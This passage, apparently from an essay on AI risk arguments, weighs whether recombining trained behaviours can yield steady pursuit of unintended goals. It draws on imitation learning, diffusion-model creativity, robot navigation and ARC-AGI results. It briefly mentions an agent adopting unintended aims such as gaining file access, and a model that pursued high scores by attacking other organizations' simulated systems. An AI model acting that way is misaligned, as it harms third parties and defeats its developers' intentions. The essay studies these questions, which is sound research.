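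The objector can use this result, since it describes an agent drifting away from its training and making mistakes more and more often. But a "mistake" here is any departure from what the demonstrator would do, which includes competent action towards something else. The quadratic growth is also a worst case. Ross and colleagues prove that if any one mistake adds at most u to the cost, the total added is at most u × T × e, where e is now the error rate in the situations the agent itself gets into. If the demonstrator could always recover from a mistake at a cost of 3, the total in our example would be at most 0.3.

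The training method DAgger is designed to keep an agent's error rate low in the situations its own actions lead to. The agent acts, an expert provides the right action for each situation it reached, and the agent trains on all the data collected so far. Reinforcement learning also trains a network on the consequences of its own actions. Compounding errors are therefore a weaker reason to expect incoherence from AI agents trained in these ways than from pure imitators.

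### New images from old patches

Image generators provide the best evidence of how far recombination can go. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that its trainers have added to images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) examines why diffusion models produce new images, when a model that learned its task of removing noise perfectly could only copy its training images. The mathematically ideal way to remove noise is to estimate which training image the noisy one came from and move towards the most likely candidates. As the picture gets closer to one candidate, that candidate becomes more likely, so the process ends at a copy of a training image.

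Kamb and Ganguli attribute the novelty to two limits on convolutional networks, a common type of image network. The network changes each pixel based only on a small window around it, and it applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. Kamb and Ganguli derived a formula for the best noise removal possible under these limits. The formula makes each window more like the training patch it most resembles, wherever that patch was in its original image. Distant windows can come to resemble patches from different images, so the result is a mosaic of training patches.

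Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and windows of three by three pixels. The formula produces a vast number of black-and-white patterns in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own window, whereas averaging would produce grey. For instance, the patterns include stripes two or more pixels wide, because a pixel at the edge of a stripe has the same colour as six of the nine pixels in its window, counting itself.

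To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network on four collections of small images. They gave the formula and each network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures one by one. In their detailed results, the median r², a measure of agreement that is 1 for a perfect match, ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across networks and collections. This is very close agreement for individual pictures, although they had to set the window size by measuring the trained networks.

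The agreement was weaker for a network with attention, which lets every part of a picture influence every other part. The median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that only copies training images. Language models also use attention, so we can't assume they recombine text in the same local way.

The experiment supports a version of premise 1, since every small patch in these pictures resembles one from training. But it also shows that this version implies little about whole pictures, which can still be far from anything in the training set.

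### Recombination and pursuit

The objector can accept all this and reply that recombination produces novelty or accidents, whereas the warnings are about steady pursuit of one outcome. For example, some of the pictures made by Kamb and Ganguli's networks show trousers with a third leg, which is new but isn't something the network was working towards. The extra leg appears because the windows are less than about five pixels wide late in the process, so distant parts of the picture turn into legs independently and nothing controls how many there are.

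A simple calculation supports this reply by showing that randomly recombined behaviours almost never look like pursuit. Suppose an agent on a line has two trained moves, one place left and one place right, and picks between them at random. After 100 steps it will typically be about 10 places from where it started. Its chance of being 100 places to the right is about 1 in 10^30.

If the agent now checks before every step which side a flag is on and moves that way, it reaches a flag 100 places to the right every time, using the same two moves. So the set of available moves neither produces pursuit nor prevents it. To pursue a goal, the agent also needs some feature that persists from step to step, tracks the outcome and guides which move it chooses.

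Such a feature can persist in two ways. The agent can work it out from each new input, as with the flag, or it can carry an earlier choice forward. The second way matters when several routes are equally good. An agent that picked a side of an obstacle at random at every step would pick the same side for ten steps only once in 512 attempts, on average.

In *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a robot policy in which, at each step, a geometric procedure lists the passages between nearby obstacles and a network picks one based on the robot's surroundings, the goal and the passage it picked before. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 96.5% of tests with as many obstacles as in the demonstrations, and in 95.2% on new maps with different numbers of obstacles. A fixed rule that always took the passage nearest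 the goal succeeded in 79.2% and 66.7%, respectively. The rule had neither learning nor memory of past choices, so we can't attribute the whole difference to memory, but Peng and colleagues also report that the learned policy switched passages less often.

A language model's earlier choices can affect its later ones because its input includes the text it has already written. A plan written at the start of a task can therefore influence every later step, but whether it does so in a given model is an empirical question.

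### Can a trained selector serve a new aim?

The objector's best answer is that the selecting feature also came from training, so it can only select for outcomes that appeared in training. Blending then becomes a claim about aims as well as moves, which is probably the strongest form of this reading.

But a selecting feature can leave the outcome open. Peng and colleagues' robot receives the position of the goal as an input, so the same trained network can walk to many different places. Chollet's picture allows for this too. If a program for rewriting texts can take "Shakespeare" as an input, a program for bringing things about could take an outcome as an input. Given an outcome that was not pursued in any training example, it would combine familiar steps in a new way to pursue it. Premise 2 would then be false even though the network had only retrieved and combined what it learned in training.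 Current AI agents carry out many different tasks that users describe to them, so it is hard to believe that they contain nothing of this kind.

The user supplies the outcome in those tasks, but the warnings are about outcomes nobody intended. An unintended outcome could play the same role if a model misread its instructions or adopted an intermediate aim, such as getting access to a file. This is the compatibility argument again, applied to an outcome instead of the direction of a flag.

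Chollet does not apply his limit to every system. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, he wrote that adapting to novelty takes a stock of reusable functions and the ability to recombine them into a new program for the task. He said language models had long lacked that ability, but OpenAI's o series had fixed this. His textbook still says that deep learning models lack it "on their own", but the warnings concern whole systems.

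A later test in the same series, ARC-AGI-3, puts AI agents in unfamiliar interactive environments. It is meant to assess whether a model can set and pursue goals independently, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*. The best score was 0.50% at the test's release in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for that model on its standard setup. At least one current system can now steer towards a goal in an unfamiliar environment. The scores don't show that a model would adopt an aim its makers hadn't intended, since winning is the intended aim in the test.

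### A narrower claim

On the blending reading, the objector is still right that recombining trained behaviours doesn't by itself produce steady pursuit of an outcome. A system pursues an outcome only if some feature selects its steps according to how they affect that outcome, and a network has such features only because training shaped them. This counts against the idea that a dangerous aim might emerge just from a large enough collection of skills.

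The objector would also have to claim that present systems' selecting features only ever serve outcomes that training displayed or that users supply, or the objection would not reassure anyone about those systems. To test this in the way Kamb and Ganguli's work suggests, researchers would specify in advance the trained behaviours and the rule for combining them, then predict what an agent does in each run in new situations. They would also have to find the features that guide the agent's choices in long tasks and change them, as Mini and colleagues did with the maze network, to see which outcomes those features can represent.

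A behavioural test could come sooner. Researchers could run agents for hundreds of steps in situations that offer an outcome that neither training nor the instructions promoted, and count how often the agents bring it about. If they did so no more often than random recombination of trained behaviours would, the narrower claim would gain support. That claim still wouldn't cover aims that training did promote, such as the high scores that Qi and colleagues' model pursued by attacking other organizations' simulated systems.
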